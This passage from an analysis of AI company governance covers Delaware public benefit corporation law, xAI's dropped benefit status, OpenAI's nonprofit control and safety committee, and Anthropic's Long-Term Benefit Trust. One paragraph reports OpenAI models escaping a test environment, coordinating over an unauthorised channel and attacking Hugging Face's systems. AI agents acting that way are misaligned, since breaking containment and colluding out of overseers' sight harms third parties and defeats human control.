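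Listing on a stock exchange may improve disclosure more than section 366 does. Stavros Gadinis told Ortutay that a public company faces many more questions, and answers them partly because securities law requires it and partly because it wants investors' trust. But those questions will mostly concern risks to investors. Gadinis has also argued that monitoring is the weakest part of Anthropic's arrangements. Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, lists corporate scandals, from Equity Funding in 1973 to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022, in which insiders knew about the trouble well before outsiders did. A report that the board writes about itself does little to help outsiders learn of such trouble sooner.

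### Who may sue

Only shareholders can ask a court to enforce the balance. Section 365 expressly provides that the public benefit rules give directors no duty to people who stand to gain from the benefit or whom the company's conduct affects. A non-shareholder who thinks Anthropic is neglecting humanity's long-term benefit has no claim, even though that benefit is the company's stated purpose.

Most shareholders of a large private company cannot sue either. Under section 367, the plaintiffs must own at least 2% of the outstanding shares, alone or together. If the company is listed on a national exchange, the minimum is 2% of the shares or shares with a market value of $2 million, whichever is less.

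| Value of the company | Shares needed to sue if unlisted | Shares needed to sue if listed |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| $100 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| $900 billion | $18 billion | $2 million |

In an unlisted company worth $900 billion, only founders, the largest investors and big technology companies that have bought a stake are likely to hold $18 billion of shares. Many of them will have helped to choose the directors they would be suing. Listing the company lowers the threshold from $18 billion to $2 million, so 200 people with $10,000 of shares each could sue together. Anthropic came under this easier rule when it became a publicly traded company on November 19, 2026 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

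Small investors who care about AI safety could therefore gain the right to sue by buying shares, but they would still have to overcome the protection for informed and disinterested decisions. Investors who think the board spends too much on safety have the same right, and they stand to gain money from suing. According to Weiss, there is no report of anyone in Delaware ever suing to enforce a PBC's social mission.

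### How a company leaves the status

A company can also stop being a PBC. In 2013, a Delaware company needed approval from 90% of the outstanding shares of each class, including nonvoting shares, to adopt or drop the status. Delaware relaxed the rule in 2015, and by 2020 the threshold was two-thirds of the voting stock. In July 2020 the state abolished the special vote. Potter Anderson describes these changes as lowering the hurdles for companies that wanted to adopt the status, but they also made it easier to drop.

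A public benefit corporation can now drop that status through an ordinary charter amendment. Under section 242 of the Delaware Code, the directors propose the amendment and a majority of the outstanding stock entitled to vote must approve it. A merger into an ordinary company needs the same majority. Under the original rule, holders of just over 10% of any class of stock could have blocked the change. Today a founder with more than half the votes can approve it alone once the board has proposed it. A company can make the status harder to drop by requiring a larger majority in its charter, but the statute leaves this optional.

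### What changes in a takeover

Directors of an ordinary company have the least freedom when they sell control of it. Since a 1986 ruling about the cosmetics company Revlon, Delaware has required them to seek the best price reasonably available. That duty underlies Gadinis's example of Musk's 2022 bid for Twitter. Ortutay explains that if Twitter had been a PBC, the law could have required its directors to consider more than the price. They could have weighed how the new owner would affect the site's users, and perhaps preferred a lower bid from someone else.

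No Delaware court had ruled on the point at the time. *Drakes Landing* settled part of it four years later, in a dispute over a much smaller company. MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, was short of cash in early 2025 and about to breach its loan agreements. Two lenders, investment funds that held about $109 million of its debt and a quarter of its shares, offered new loans in return for the right to convert what they were owed into shares, which would raise their stake to nearly 85%. The conversion price was $2.25 a share, which Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties of PBC Directors* (2026) calls a substantial discount to the price in the company's 2021 fundraising. A committee of three independent directors approved the deal without a shareholder vote, and other shareholders sued, alleging that the committee had not searched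 properly for a better offer.

The court held that a PBC's directors have no duty to get the highest price, because that would contradict the balancing the statute requires. It left open whether judges should examine the sale of a PBC more closely than its everyday decisions and ask whether the directors' balancing was reasonable. It then dismissed the case because the shareholders had complained only about money. Sidley explains that the shareholders needed facts about all three interests to show that the directors were uninformed. They later argued that the committee had done no balancing, but the court found this argument too late and unsupported.

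This supports Gadinis's reading of the Twitter case, since a PBC's board may now turn down a rich buyer for the sake of its mission. But the same protection covered the directors in *Drakes Landing*, who had handed control to two lenders at a discount. The court did not have to consider whether the new owners would serve students well, because the plaintiffs had not raised the question. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco conclude in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that a board with a rational purpose should have "significant protection and flexibility". This helps conscientious boards, but it also helps careless ones that keep orderly minutes.

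Some lawyers call PBC status a "sweet pill", a milder version of the "poison pill" that companies use against hostile bidders. On this view, directors may refuse a higher offer from a buyer who won't support the mission, and might even be required to. But if a bidder offers twice the market price, shareholders can elect directors who will accept it. Preventing this would require a safeguard that PBC status does not provide, such as a mission guardian with power over the board.

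### Whether an ordinary company could do the same

Weiss thinks that directors who want to put safety first hardly need a special legal form. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must serve shareholders, but they may protect other people when doing so is good for the business in the long run. An unsafe AI product can bring lawsuits, regulators and bad publicity, so directors can usually make that case honestly. Shareholders who challenge them must prove bad faith or waste under the business judgment rule. Some scholars believe this makes the duty to maximise shareholders' wealth practically unenforceable against directors who don't admit to ignoring it. Weiss is also sceptical of profit caps and of outside guardians who lack informal control.

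Weiss adds two reasons that apply mainly to startups. First, investors can agree in advance not to bring certain claims, and Delaware courts have upheld narrow agreements of this kind, though not for intentional breaches of duty. Second, venture capitalists rarely sue founders, because a reputation for doing so would lose them future deals. The second reason is much weaker once a company is listed, because a fund that trades the company's shares on an exchange does not depend on founders' goodwill.

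The argument is persuasive for everyday decisions about testing and release, but Weiss recognises an exception for a company about to be sold for cash. Directors can then no longer appeal to shareholders' long-run interests, and they generally may not favour anyone over the shareholders. This was the situation in the Twitter case, and it is where the PBC form makes its clearest legal difference.

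PBC status also lets directors say openly that they chose to earn less. An ordinary board that delays a model has to describe the delay as good business or risk giving a plaintiff the admission they need. The founders' letter in Anthropic's prospectus, which Gadinis quotes, describes holding back the company's most capable model as "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". An ordinary company could have written that too, but it would have had to add that it expected to earn the money back. This openness has some public value because outsiders can hold a company to its publicly stated reasons, even if they cannot do so in court.

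Critics of OpenAI's restructuring had the opposite worry, that directors would neglect the mission. They called a PBC's obligation to its public benefit "toothless in practice". Weiss largely accepts this, but replies that any Delaware company can write stronger safeguards into its charter or into contracts with shareholders, such as a veto over decisions that affect safety. If so, a company's charter and contracts are better evidence of its commitment to its mission than its PBC status.

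Weiss expects PBC status to be only a small disadvantage for companies, because investors find it more familiar than other unusual structures. Ortutay reports that shareholders in general are less keen on it, since it shifts power from them to the board. Anthropic's early fundraising exceeded the industry benchmark by ten to twenty times, but Weiss attributes this to the company's rare appeal to investors, so it is weak evidence about how an unknown startup would fare as a PBC.

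### How xAI gave up the status

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a benefit corporation under Nevada law, which has stricter reporting rules than Delaware law. The company's declared aim was a "material positive impact on society and the environment". According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, Nevada required xAI to have an outside party assess its compliance every year and to publish a report on its impact.

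In May 2024 xAI ended its public benefit corporation status without announcing it. Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI at the time, according to *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, MediaPost's account of a CNBC investigation. The change became public only in 2025, after the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology found the company's filings. The nonprofit accused xAI of using the status for publicity and then abandoning it. A Dailymotion summary of CNBC's report adds that xAI never published an impact report, and that Musk's lawyer was still describing it as a public benefit corporation in court papers against OpenAI in May 2025.

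The missing report is less damning than it sounds, because xAI held the status so briefly that at most one annual report can have fallen due. Its silence about giving up the status matters more, because it shows that a company can drop the legal duty and keep the goodwill that comes with the name for a year because nobody has noticed. Delaware's rules offer a little more protection, since a PBC must identify itself as one in every notice of a shareholders' meeting, so at least shareholders could notice the change.

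xAI later merged with Musk's social network X, and SpaceX then absorbed the combined business. The prospectus that SpaceX filed in June 2026 described the "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode of its Grok chatbot as giving users "greater flexibility and control". Gadinis traces these features to the way the company makes money. xAI relies heavily on advertising, which pays more when people keep talking to the chatbot, and a less constrained chatbot holds their attention better. Anthropic sells mainly to banks, insurers, drugmakers and other businesses that want predictable behaviour, and has promised to keep Claude free of advertising. On that account, xAI would have had much the same reason to loosen Grok's limits if it had remained a benefit corporation, and its directors could probably have defended the decision as a balanced one.

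## Nonprofit control of a company: OpenAI

PBC status lets directors put a company's mission ahead of profit, but shareholders can replace directors who do so. OpenAI has tried a stronger safeguard, in which a charity has had the legal power since 2019 to choose who runs the business, and no shareholder can vote out the charity's directors. In November 2023 those directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but within days he was reinstated and most of them had left the board.

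### The charity of 2015

OpenAI's founders wanted to stop a company that answered to shareholders from being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. They were concerned about Google because it owned DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory. In a 2015 email, Sam Altman suggested to Elon Musk that they start a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and staff would earn what they might at a successful startup. Not For Private Gain (2025), a coalition of legal scholars, AI researchers, nonprofit leaders and former OpenAI employees, quotes the email in an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

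The founders incorporated the nonprofit in Delaware that December. Its certificate of incorporation ruled out private gain and irrevocably dedicated its property to safe AI research (Latsonas, 2026, *The Punctilio of Humanity*). Under this nondistribution constraint, no investor could demand a return, sue the directors for giving up revenue or sell the organisation to the highest bidder.

The constraint also prevented OpenAI from raising money by selling shares. Its early backers pledged $1 billion, according to Weiss, but the coalition puts the donations OpenAI raised as a nonprofit at $130.5 million. By 2019 OpenAI expected to need billions of dollars for computing capacity and staff.

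### The capped-profit company of 2019

In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary, which could take investors' money and give employees a stake in its profits. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and OpenAI added four rules to keep investors from taking control.

Investors and employees had to sign agreements that put the OpenAI Charter, a statement of the organisation's principles, ahead of their own returns. Only a minority of the charity's directors could hold a stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests conflicted with the mission. AGI would belong to the charity, and Microsoft, the most important investor, would have no rights to it. OpenAI also capped the profit that investors and employees could make and promised the rest to the charity. More unusually, the Charter promised that if a safety-conscious rival came close to building AGI first,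 OpenAI would stop competing and help it.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, gives the maximum cap as 100 times the investment. Under that cap, an investor who paid $10 million for the right to 1% of the subsidiary's profits could receive up to $1 billion.

| Total profits paid out | 1% of the profits | Investor receives | Charity receives from this stake |
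|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $500 million | $500 million | Nothing |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
| $500 billion | $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion |

This investor gains nothing from total profits above $100 billion, but below that level, each extra dollar is worth as much to it as in an ordinary company. The cap was therefore a plan for sharing extraordinary wealth and did little to restrain anyone before that wealth existed. Microsoft had invested $13 billion, so a cap of 100 times its investment would have let it collect $1.3 trillion. OpenAI has not published the details of the caps, and some may have been lower.

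Weiss also objects that many investors in AI startups want something other than a share of the profits. A large technology company may invest to get early access to new models or to create customers for its other products. Microsoft could earn money by renting computing capacity to OpenAI or by putting OpenAI's models into its own software. A cap on its investment returns would not limit that income.

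The second is that a cap changes investors' appetite for risk. Suppose the investor in the table can have a certain $1 billion if the company releases a model now, or an even chance of $4 billion or nothing if the company spends two more years on safety. Without a cap, waiting is worth $2 billion on average. With the cap, it is worth only $500 million, so the investor will push for an early release. But a cap can also discourage a reckless release. One with a one in ten chance of earning $20 billion is worth $2 billion on average to an uncapped investor, but only $100 million to a capped one. Caps discourage financial gambles, so their effect on public safety depends on whether the gamble is the careful course or the reckless one.

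### How the board lost in November 2023

In May 2023 Altman told the US Congress that OpenAI's unusual structure kept it focused on its long-term mission. Six months later the charity's board dismissed him. The board publicly accused him of not being consistently candid with it, but gave no examples. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said the aim was to "strengthen OpenAI and make it more able to achieve its mission".

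Nearly all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Microsoft promised them all jobs and was central to the negotiations over Altman's return. The directors agreed to reinstate him, and most of those who had dismissed him left the board. Most of their replacements had held senior positions in government or the technology industry.

The directors had formal control throughout, since they could appoint and dismiss the chief executive and every investor had agreed in writing that the mission came first. Their opponents had informal control because they held three things OpenAI could not do without.

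The first was skilled labour. AI researchers were scarce, and other companies were eager to hire them. A worker who threatens to resign usually risks a period without pay, but OpenAI's employees had a standing job offer from a company that already had access to much of OpenAI's technology.

OpenAI also depended on Microsoft for money and computing capacity. Much of Microsoft's investment was reportedly in credits for its cloud computing service, and OpenAI had so far received only a fraction of the $10 billion Microsoft had promised that January. Altman had said earlier in the year that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off access to its servers.

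The third was the chance to sell shares. OpenAI's employees could not sell their stakes on a stock exchange, only in sales to outside investors that the company arranged. After the dismissal, investors began to pull out of such deals and considered valuing the shares at zero. After Altman returned, a sale to the investment firm Thrive Capital closed in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. A stake worth $1 million at the old price was now worth about $2.8 million.

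The board's position was even weaker than this suggests. If the directors had held firm, most of the staff would have moved to Microsoft, which no charity controls, and continued the same work there. Even a board that cared only about the mission would have had good reason to back down. Weiss argues more generally that a guardian whose interests perfectly match the public's may still yield to profit-seeking stakeholders if the company would otherwise fail.

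The profit caps covered both the employees and Microsoft but made no visible difference. OpenAI was worth far too little in 2023 for returns to reach a cap of up to 100 times the original investment, so people with capped stakes still had a great deal to lose.

### Testing the theory of amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart, who co-wrote the earlier model of private prisons, and Luigi Zingales coined the term *amoral drift* for the way companies gradually abandon their social commitments under market pressure. Their theory concerns companies with many small shareholders. Suppose a bidder offers each shareholder an extra $10 a share and plans to raise profits by polluting a river. A shareholder might give up $50 to save the river if the decision were theirs alone. But one vote among a million hardly affects the result, so they take the $10. Directors who foresee such a bid will pollute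 the river themselves to keep their jobs.

The *Harvard Law Review* chapter argues that OpenAI addressed the wrong problem when it took power away from shareholders. OpenAI paid its employees and its main supplier partly in claims on future profit, which turned them into "superstakeholders". They wanted profit as much as any shareholder and, unlike a shareholder, could cripple the company by leaving. The chapter concludes that drift towards profit may be inevitable at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

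The events of November 2023 strongly support this theory's claim about power but are much weaker evidence for its claim about motive. The chapter calls its own account of what happened speculative. Employees may have thought the directors were wrong about Altman, admired him, or believed that the dismissal would damage the mission. Even employees with no shares would have feared for their jobs in a collapsing company. The chapter predicts that salaried staff will prefer stability, and Altman's return was the stable outcome. Microsoft would also have had power over OpenAI without a financial stake, because it supplied most of OpenAI's computing capacity.

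Weiss's idea of informal control explains the result without assuming that anyone was greedy. The theory of amoral drift adds the prediction that the people with this power will keep using it to raise profits. Later events partly support this prediction. Not For Private Gain cites reports that investors made new funding conditional on the removal of the profit caps, and OpenAI removed them in 2025. But OpenAI also planned to end the charity's control of the company, and two state attorneys general prevented that. The theory covers founders, investors, employees and suppliers but omits attorneys general, who held a legal power that nobody could defeat by threatening to resign.

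The chapter suggests ways to change what superstakeholders want. A company could pay employees in shares whose number depends on its safety record. But someone would have to measure safety, and an award that matures after three years will not restrain a researcher whose work becomes dangerous in twenty. The company could instead pay employees in cash, borrowed through bonds that it need not repay if it meets its social goals. Lenders would have to be willing to lose money for a good cause, and such lenders are unlikely to supply nearly as much as AI developers need.

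### The case against the directors

Another reading of November 2023 is that the directors misused a power for which they answered to almost nobody. They chose their own successors, and the *Harvard Law Review* chapter notes that usually only a nonprofit's directors and the attorney general can sue over a breach of the board's duties. Employees and donors therefore had no practical legal way to challenge the dismissal. A few people could endanger an organisation worth tens of billions of dollars without having to justify their decision to anyone, and on this reading the revolt was the only way to hold them accountable.

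Weiss's argument about competence supports this reading. A board may neglect safety because it has a conflict of interest or because it does not understand the issue. Appointing disinterested outsiders removes the conflict but may make the board's understanding worse, because outsiders know less about the company than its founders do. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter likewise suggests that OpenAI's directors may have been too far from daily work to foresee how employees and Microsoft would react. A law firm's review for the new board concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

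On the other hand, a board is a weak safeguard if it can dismiss a chief executive only when the staff and the largest investor agree. OpenAI had told its investors that the mission could cost them some or all of their stake. If the directors honestly believed that Altman was withholding information they needed to oversee a dangerous technology, dismissing him was a proper use of their power. Their failure to explain themselves hurt them under either reading, because employees had to choose between a leader they knew and accusations they could not assess.

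The episode suggests that a nonprofit board can make a serious decision badly, and that formal independence from investors does not make a board independent of the people and suppliers it relies on. It is poor evidence that public-interest institutions seek power, since the independent directors held no shares in OpenAI and most of the board lost their seats over the dismissal.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

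In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that would run its own operations. The nonprofit would receive shares and spend its money on health care, education and science. OpenAI argued that donations and capped investments could not cover the cost of developing AGI.

The "Not For Private Gain" letter of April 2025 asked the two attorneys general to stop the plan. It argued that OpenAI's legal purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and that building AGI was only one way to pursue it. According to the letter, control over a leading developer served that purpose better than any amount of money could, so selling that control would go against the charity's certificate of incorporation.

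The letter also objected that the attorneys general would lose their power to enforce the mission against the people running the business. Only shareholders could then enforce it, and they stood to gain when directors gave more weight to profit. Removing the profit caps would also give investors the profits above those caps, which OpenAI had promised to humanity. If AGI proved as valuable as OpenAI expected, those could be most of the profits.

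By early May OpenAI had agreed to leave the nonprofit in control, but it still rejected its critics' legal case. In a letter to California's attorney general that month, OpenAI (2025) replied to a separate petition, maintaining that it had met all its legal obligations and that many of the petition's arguments would "collapse under a fair account of the facts". The revised plan did not satisfy the coalition, which pointed out that the PBC's directors would have no primary duty to the mission unless the company's certificate of incorporation gave them one.

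### The 2025 recapitalisation

OpenAI completed its restructuring on October 28, 2025. The charity became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26% of the company, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors owned the remaining 47%. All now hold ordinary stock with no cap on its value.

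The Foundation's control comes from separate Class N shares, which carry the sole right to appoint the company's directors. Bracy and Aguilar (2026) point out in their commentary *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell its entire 26% stake and still choose the company's board. Only the Foundation's own board can decide to give up the Class N shares.

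Other shareholders also have some power over the directors. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) notes that a two-thirds shareholder vote can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months. Shareholders other than the Foundation owned 74% of the company at the time of the restructuring, so if votes follow shareholdings, they could reach two-thirds without the Foundation's support. They could not choose the replacements, but they might remove a director who put the mission first at great expense.

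The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. A 26% stake worth $130 billion implies a company worth $500 billion, so if the number of shares stayed the same, the warrant would pay out once the company was worth more than about $5 trillion. The coalition worried that this gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed when caution would serve the public better. People who run a charity often want it to do more, even if they have no personal stake, and the Foundation has announced $25 billion for health and for making society more resilient to AI. The New York Times described the Foundation as the country's largest charity in a December 2026 report, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

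### What the attorneys general obtained

Both attorneys general attached conditions. California's are in an agreement that the California Department of Justice (2025) signed with OpenAI, and Delaware's are in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

The most important condition is that on safety and security issues, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This largely answers the coalition's objection about duties, but only for those issues. On pricing, lobbying or which products to build, the directors may also weigh shareholders' interests, as any other PBC's directors do.

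The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the company develops and releases its models. It can order the company to reduce a risk or halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot serve on the company's board but can attend all its meetings as an observer.

The company needs the Foundation's written consent to change its mission, sell itself or create new shares that can vote on directors. The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights. The attorney general may hire experts to examine the plan at the Foundation's expense. OpenAI must also publish a report every year on its progress towards its mission, which is more than Delaware law requires of a PBC.

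Several of these protections depend on terms the public cannot see. The agreement gives the committee an "effective approval right" over safety and security decisions, but leaves the details to a separate contract and an unpublished board resolution from September 2024. It requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent and lets the company's board decide who qualifies. The company must publish the OpenAI Charter and use its principles, but the coalition notes that the Charter's promise to stop competing and help a rival is not legally binding because it is not in the company's certificate of incorporation.

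The Foundation also lost its reserved right to govern AGI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology no longer exclude AGI. The Foundation now controls day-to-day management only through its power over the board and over safety. The coalition judged the result much better than the December 2024 proposal but worse than OpenAI's existing structure.

### The safety committee's first year

At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in 2026, Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, and that its requests for information had caused delays on many other occasions. He said he had met no resistance. Not For Private Gain (2026), which reports the testimony in a review of OpenAI's compliance, found this encouraging but noted that outsiders do not know when or why the committee acted.

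The testimony about a delay of a few weeks is the best evidence that the charity's formal power still works. When the board tried to replace the company's chief executive in 2023, employees' jobs and shares seemed to depend on the outcome. A short delay threatens neither, so people with informal control have less reason to resist it. The testimony does not show whether the committee could stop a product on which the company's finances depended.

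In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. By the coalition's account, about 1,200 AI agents exchanged messages through a channel OpenAI had not authorised, and around 700 of them joined the attack. On June 27, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that the test did not have to be stopped. When the agents crashed an internal server on July 4, the company patched it and resumed such tests three days later.

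These were decisions about safety and security, the area where the attorneys general had preserved the charity's authority. The coalition could not establish whether the committee knew about the earlier warnings. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation. But the committee's main power is to stop the release of a model, and this accident happened while OpenAI was still testing one. Preventing it would have required someone to follow events inside the company as they happened. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to helping them.

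### Two boards with mostly the same members

The Foundation controls the company by choosing its directors, but this control matters little if the same people sit on both boards. In October 2025 the Foundation had eight directors, and all except Kolter were also directors of the company. The agreements gave the Foundation a year to add a second director who would sit only on its own board.

In July 2026 OpenAI appointed David Vélez and Robin Vince, two finance executives who run companies that are OpenAI customers, to the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and the company. Paul Christiano's appointment followed on September 9. He is a former OpenAI employee who founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, and later advised the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Foundation announced him as one of its directors and a non-voting observer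 at the company, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he had joined both boards.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he believes there is a meaningful risk of humans irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term, and that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He joined the safety committee to help with oversight, and said that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices. He urged people to judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

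A year after the restructuring, critics published the *OpenAI Report Card*, which counts two of the 11 directors on the Foundation's board as serving only there. The count is correct. OpenAI's page lists eight directors, three more were appointed in 2026, and of the 11 only Kolter and Christiano are not also directors of the company.

The card also concludes that Christiano's appointment met the minimum requirement about seven weeks before the deadline. This is true of Delaware's condition, which requires at least two directors who do not serve on the company's board. California's agreement instead requires that "at least one current NFP director", besides Kolter, serve only on the nonprofit's board within a year. Christiano was not a director when OpenAI signed the agreement, so the clause, read literally, required one of the seven people then on both boards to leave the company's board.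 OpenAI's own page supports this reading, because it promised that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving only there. California could still accept Christiano's appointment, since it adds the independent voice the clause was presumably meant to secure, but then none of the seven would have to leave the company's board.

| Foundation board | Directors | Also on the company's board | Share on both |
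|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 8 | 7 | 88% |
| If one of those directors had left the company's board | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| After the 2026 appointments | 11 | 9 | 82% |

In a simple majority vote, the nine people who sit on both boards can outvote Kolter and Christiano whenever the nine agree. In effect, the company's directors choose themselves and decide whether to remove themselves. The agreement requires them to attend annual training on their separate duties to each organisation, but training cannot make them as detached as someone with no role at the company.

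The documents don't fully support two of the card's other complaints. The card claims that the agreement requires the Foundation to staff its safety committee properly, but the agreement has no such clause. It requires the company to give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, and lets the Foundation's board settle any disagreement. If the committee lacks help, the Foundation's directors can demand it. The card also accuses OpenAI of removing safety from its mission, but its evidence concerns the wording of a mission statement. The agreement preserved the mission in the Foundation's certificate of incorporation, and long-term safety remains one of the Charter's principles.

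The card has stronger evidence about conflicts of interest. Using documents from the Musk trial, it reports that Altman has more than $2 billion invested in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. It also reports that Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held shares in the chip company Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it. These holdings do not prove that anyone acted improperly, but they show why it matters that the company's own board decides which directors count as independent.

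### Lawsuits, investigations and the share listing

Musk, who had helped fund the original charity, sued OpenAI and Altman in 2024. He accused them of betraying its mission by working with Microsoft to make money from its technology. By then he owned a competitor, and in February 2025 he led a group that offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI. Altman rejected the offer. When the attorneys general allowed the restructuring, Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff told Bloomberg Law that they could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct through a hastily arranged deal". In May 2026 a jury found against Musk.

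The attorneys general can still act if they think the Foundation is neglecting its purpose, because their authority does not depend on Musk's case. However, it is uncertain how a court would apply such a broad purpose. Latsonas doubts that a duty to "humanity" can bind anyone in practice, though the specific conditions of 2025 are easier to enforce.

State officials have also begun to examine OpenAI as a consumer business. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reported that in June 2026, 42 attorneys general were investigating the company's treatment of users, their data and children. New York's attorney general demanded documents on subjects including advertising, health data and the methods OpenAI uses to keep people engaged. Any company could face such an inquiry, whatever its structure. California's attorney general is separately investigating the attack on Hugging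 Face, according to the report card.

OpenAI, valued at $852 billion, filed confidentially for a stock market listing days before the 42-state investigation became public. In September Not For Private Gain cited reports that the listing would come in 2027 or sooner. The coalition wants OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights and the safety committee's contract will survive a listing. Under the agreement, the Foundation can appoint directors for as long as it holds the Class N shares, and new investors cannot take that power away. Investors could still sell their shares when the committee delays a model. The share price would then fall, and employees paid in the same shares would see their wealth drop that day. In 2023 employees had to wait until the next private sale to learn how much money a boardroom decision had cost them.

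## Trust control of a company: Anthropic

Anthropic lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no claim on the company's profits, choose most of its directors. The trust has much the same job as the OpenAI Foundation, but it doesn't grow richer as the company does. Anthropic's founders chose this arrangement deliberately, whereas OpenAI has a charity above it because it began as one. Anthropic's founders also gave stockholders a way to overrule the trust. The share listing of November 2026 changed who can use that override and gave the founders a majority of the votes on most shareholder matters.

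### How the trust works

The trust owns a single share of Class T stock. According to Anthropic's preliminary prospectus, the share pays nothing and carries no vote on general shareholder business, but it lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the directors. Under the original plan, which the company's lawyers described on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance in 2023, the trust started with one of five seats and would gain two more as time passed or the company raised enough money. According to Zinner's newsletter article *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), which draws on the final prospectus, the trust has had the right to elect four of seven directors since February 2026.

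A majority of the sitting trustees appoints each new trustee after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on the number of terms. The trust has five seats, four of which are filled. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four trustees. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the chair. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs.

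Anthropic lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise it wants its trustees to have, but none of these four made a career in it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the preliminary prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Trustees without safety expertise can still pick capable directors, but they will depend more on what the company tells them about its models.

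The trustees also have no direct say over those models. The prospectus gives the trust no authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). OpenAI's safety committee can order a release halted, but Anthropic's trustees would have to persuade the directors to stop it, or replace directors who refused, which takes time.

Early warning is therefore important. The charter in force in October 2026 required Anthropic to notify the trust before taking certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of its shares. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, describes this requirement and presumes that the notice gives the trust time to act through its directors.

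The same post shows how easily the trust's majority can lapse. A director the trust had chosen resigned in May, and by early October the trustees had not replaced him. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust went without a majority for about five months, though it could have restored it by appointing one director.

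### What Anthropic has published

Until late October 2026, outsiders could read the company's charter but not the agreement that governs the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, warned that stockholders might be able to overrule or abolish the trust on terms outsiders could not check. Its sequel, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, examined the charter and found that changing the trust's position there required a special voting threshold, which reassured the critics only slightly. The charter that loops read in October gave shareholders no way around the trust, because converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent as well as large majorities of several classes of stock. From this, loops inferred that the means of dismantling the trust must be in the unpublished agreement.

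On October 22, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, still described the trust as opaque and its terms as undisclosed. Four days later, Anthropic filed the trust agreement, the founders' agreement and a stockholders' agreement as exhibits to its prospectus. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists them. The complaint about secrecy therefore no longer applies to the trust's own terms.

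The October charter referred to a private voting agreement to which the trust was a party, and loops thought the agreement might require the trust to choose certain directors. Rijo's list contains no document of that name, though such agreements usually end when a company lists its shares. Outsiders can find out who elects the directors, but Anthropic blacked out large parts of its contracts with suppliers, including the revenue targets it must meet before it can draw on some of Google's funding.

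### The independent board at Ben & Jerry's

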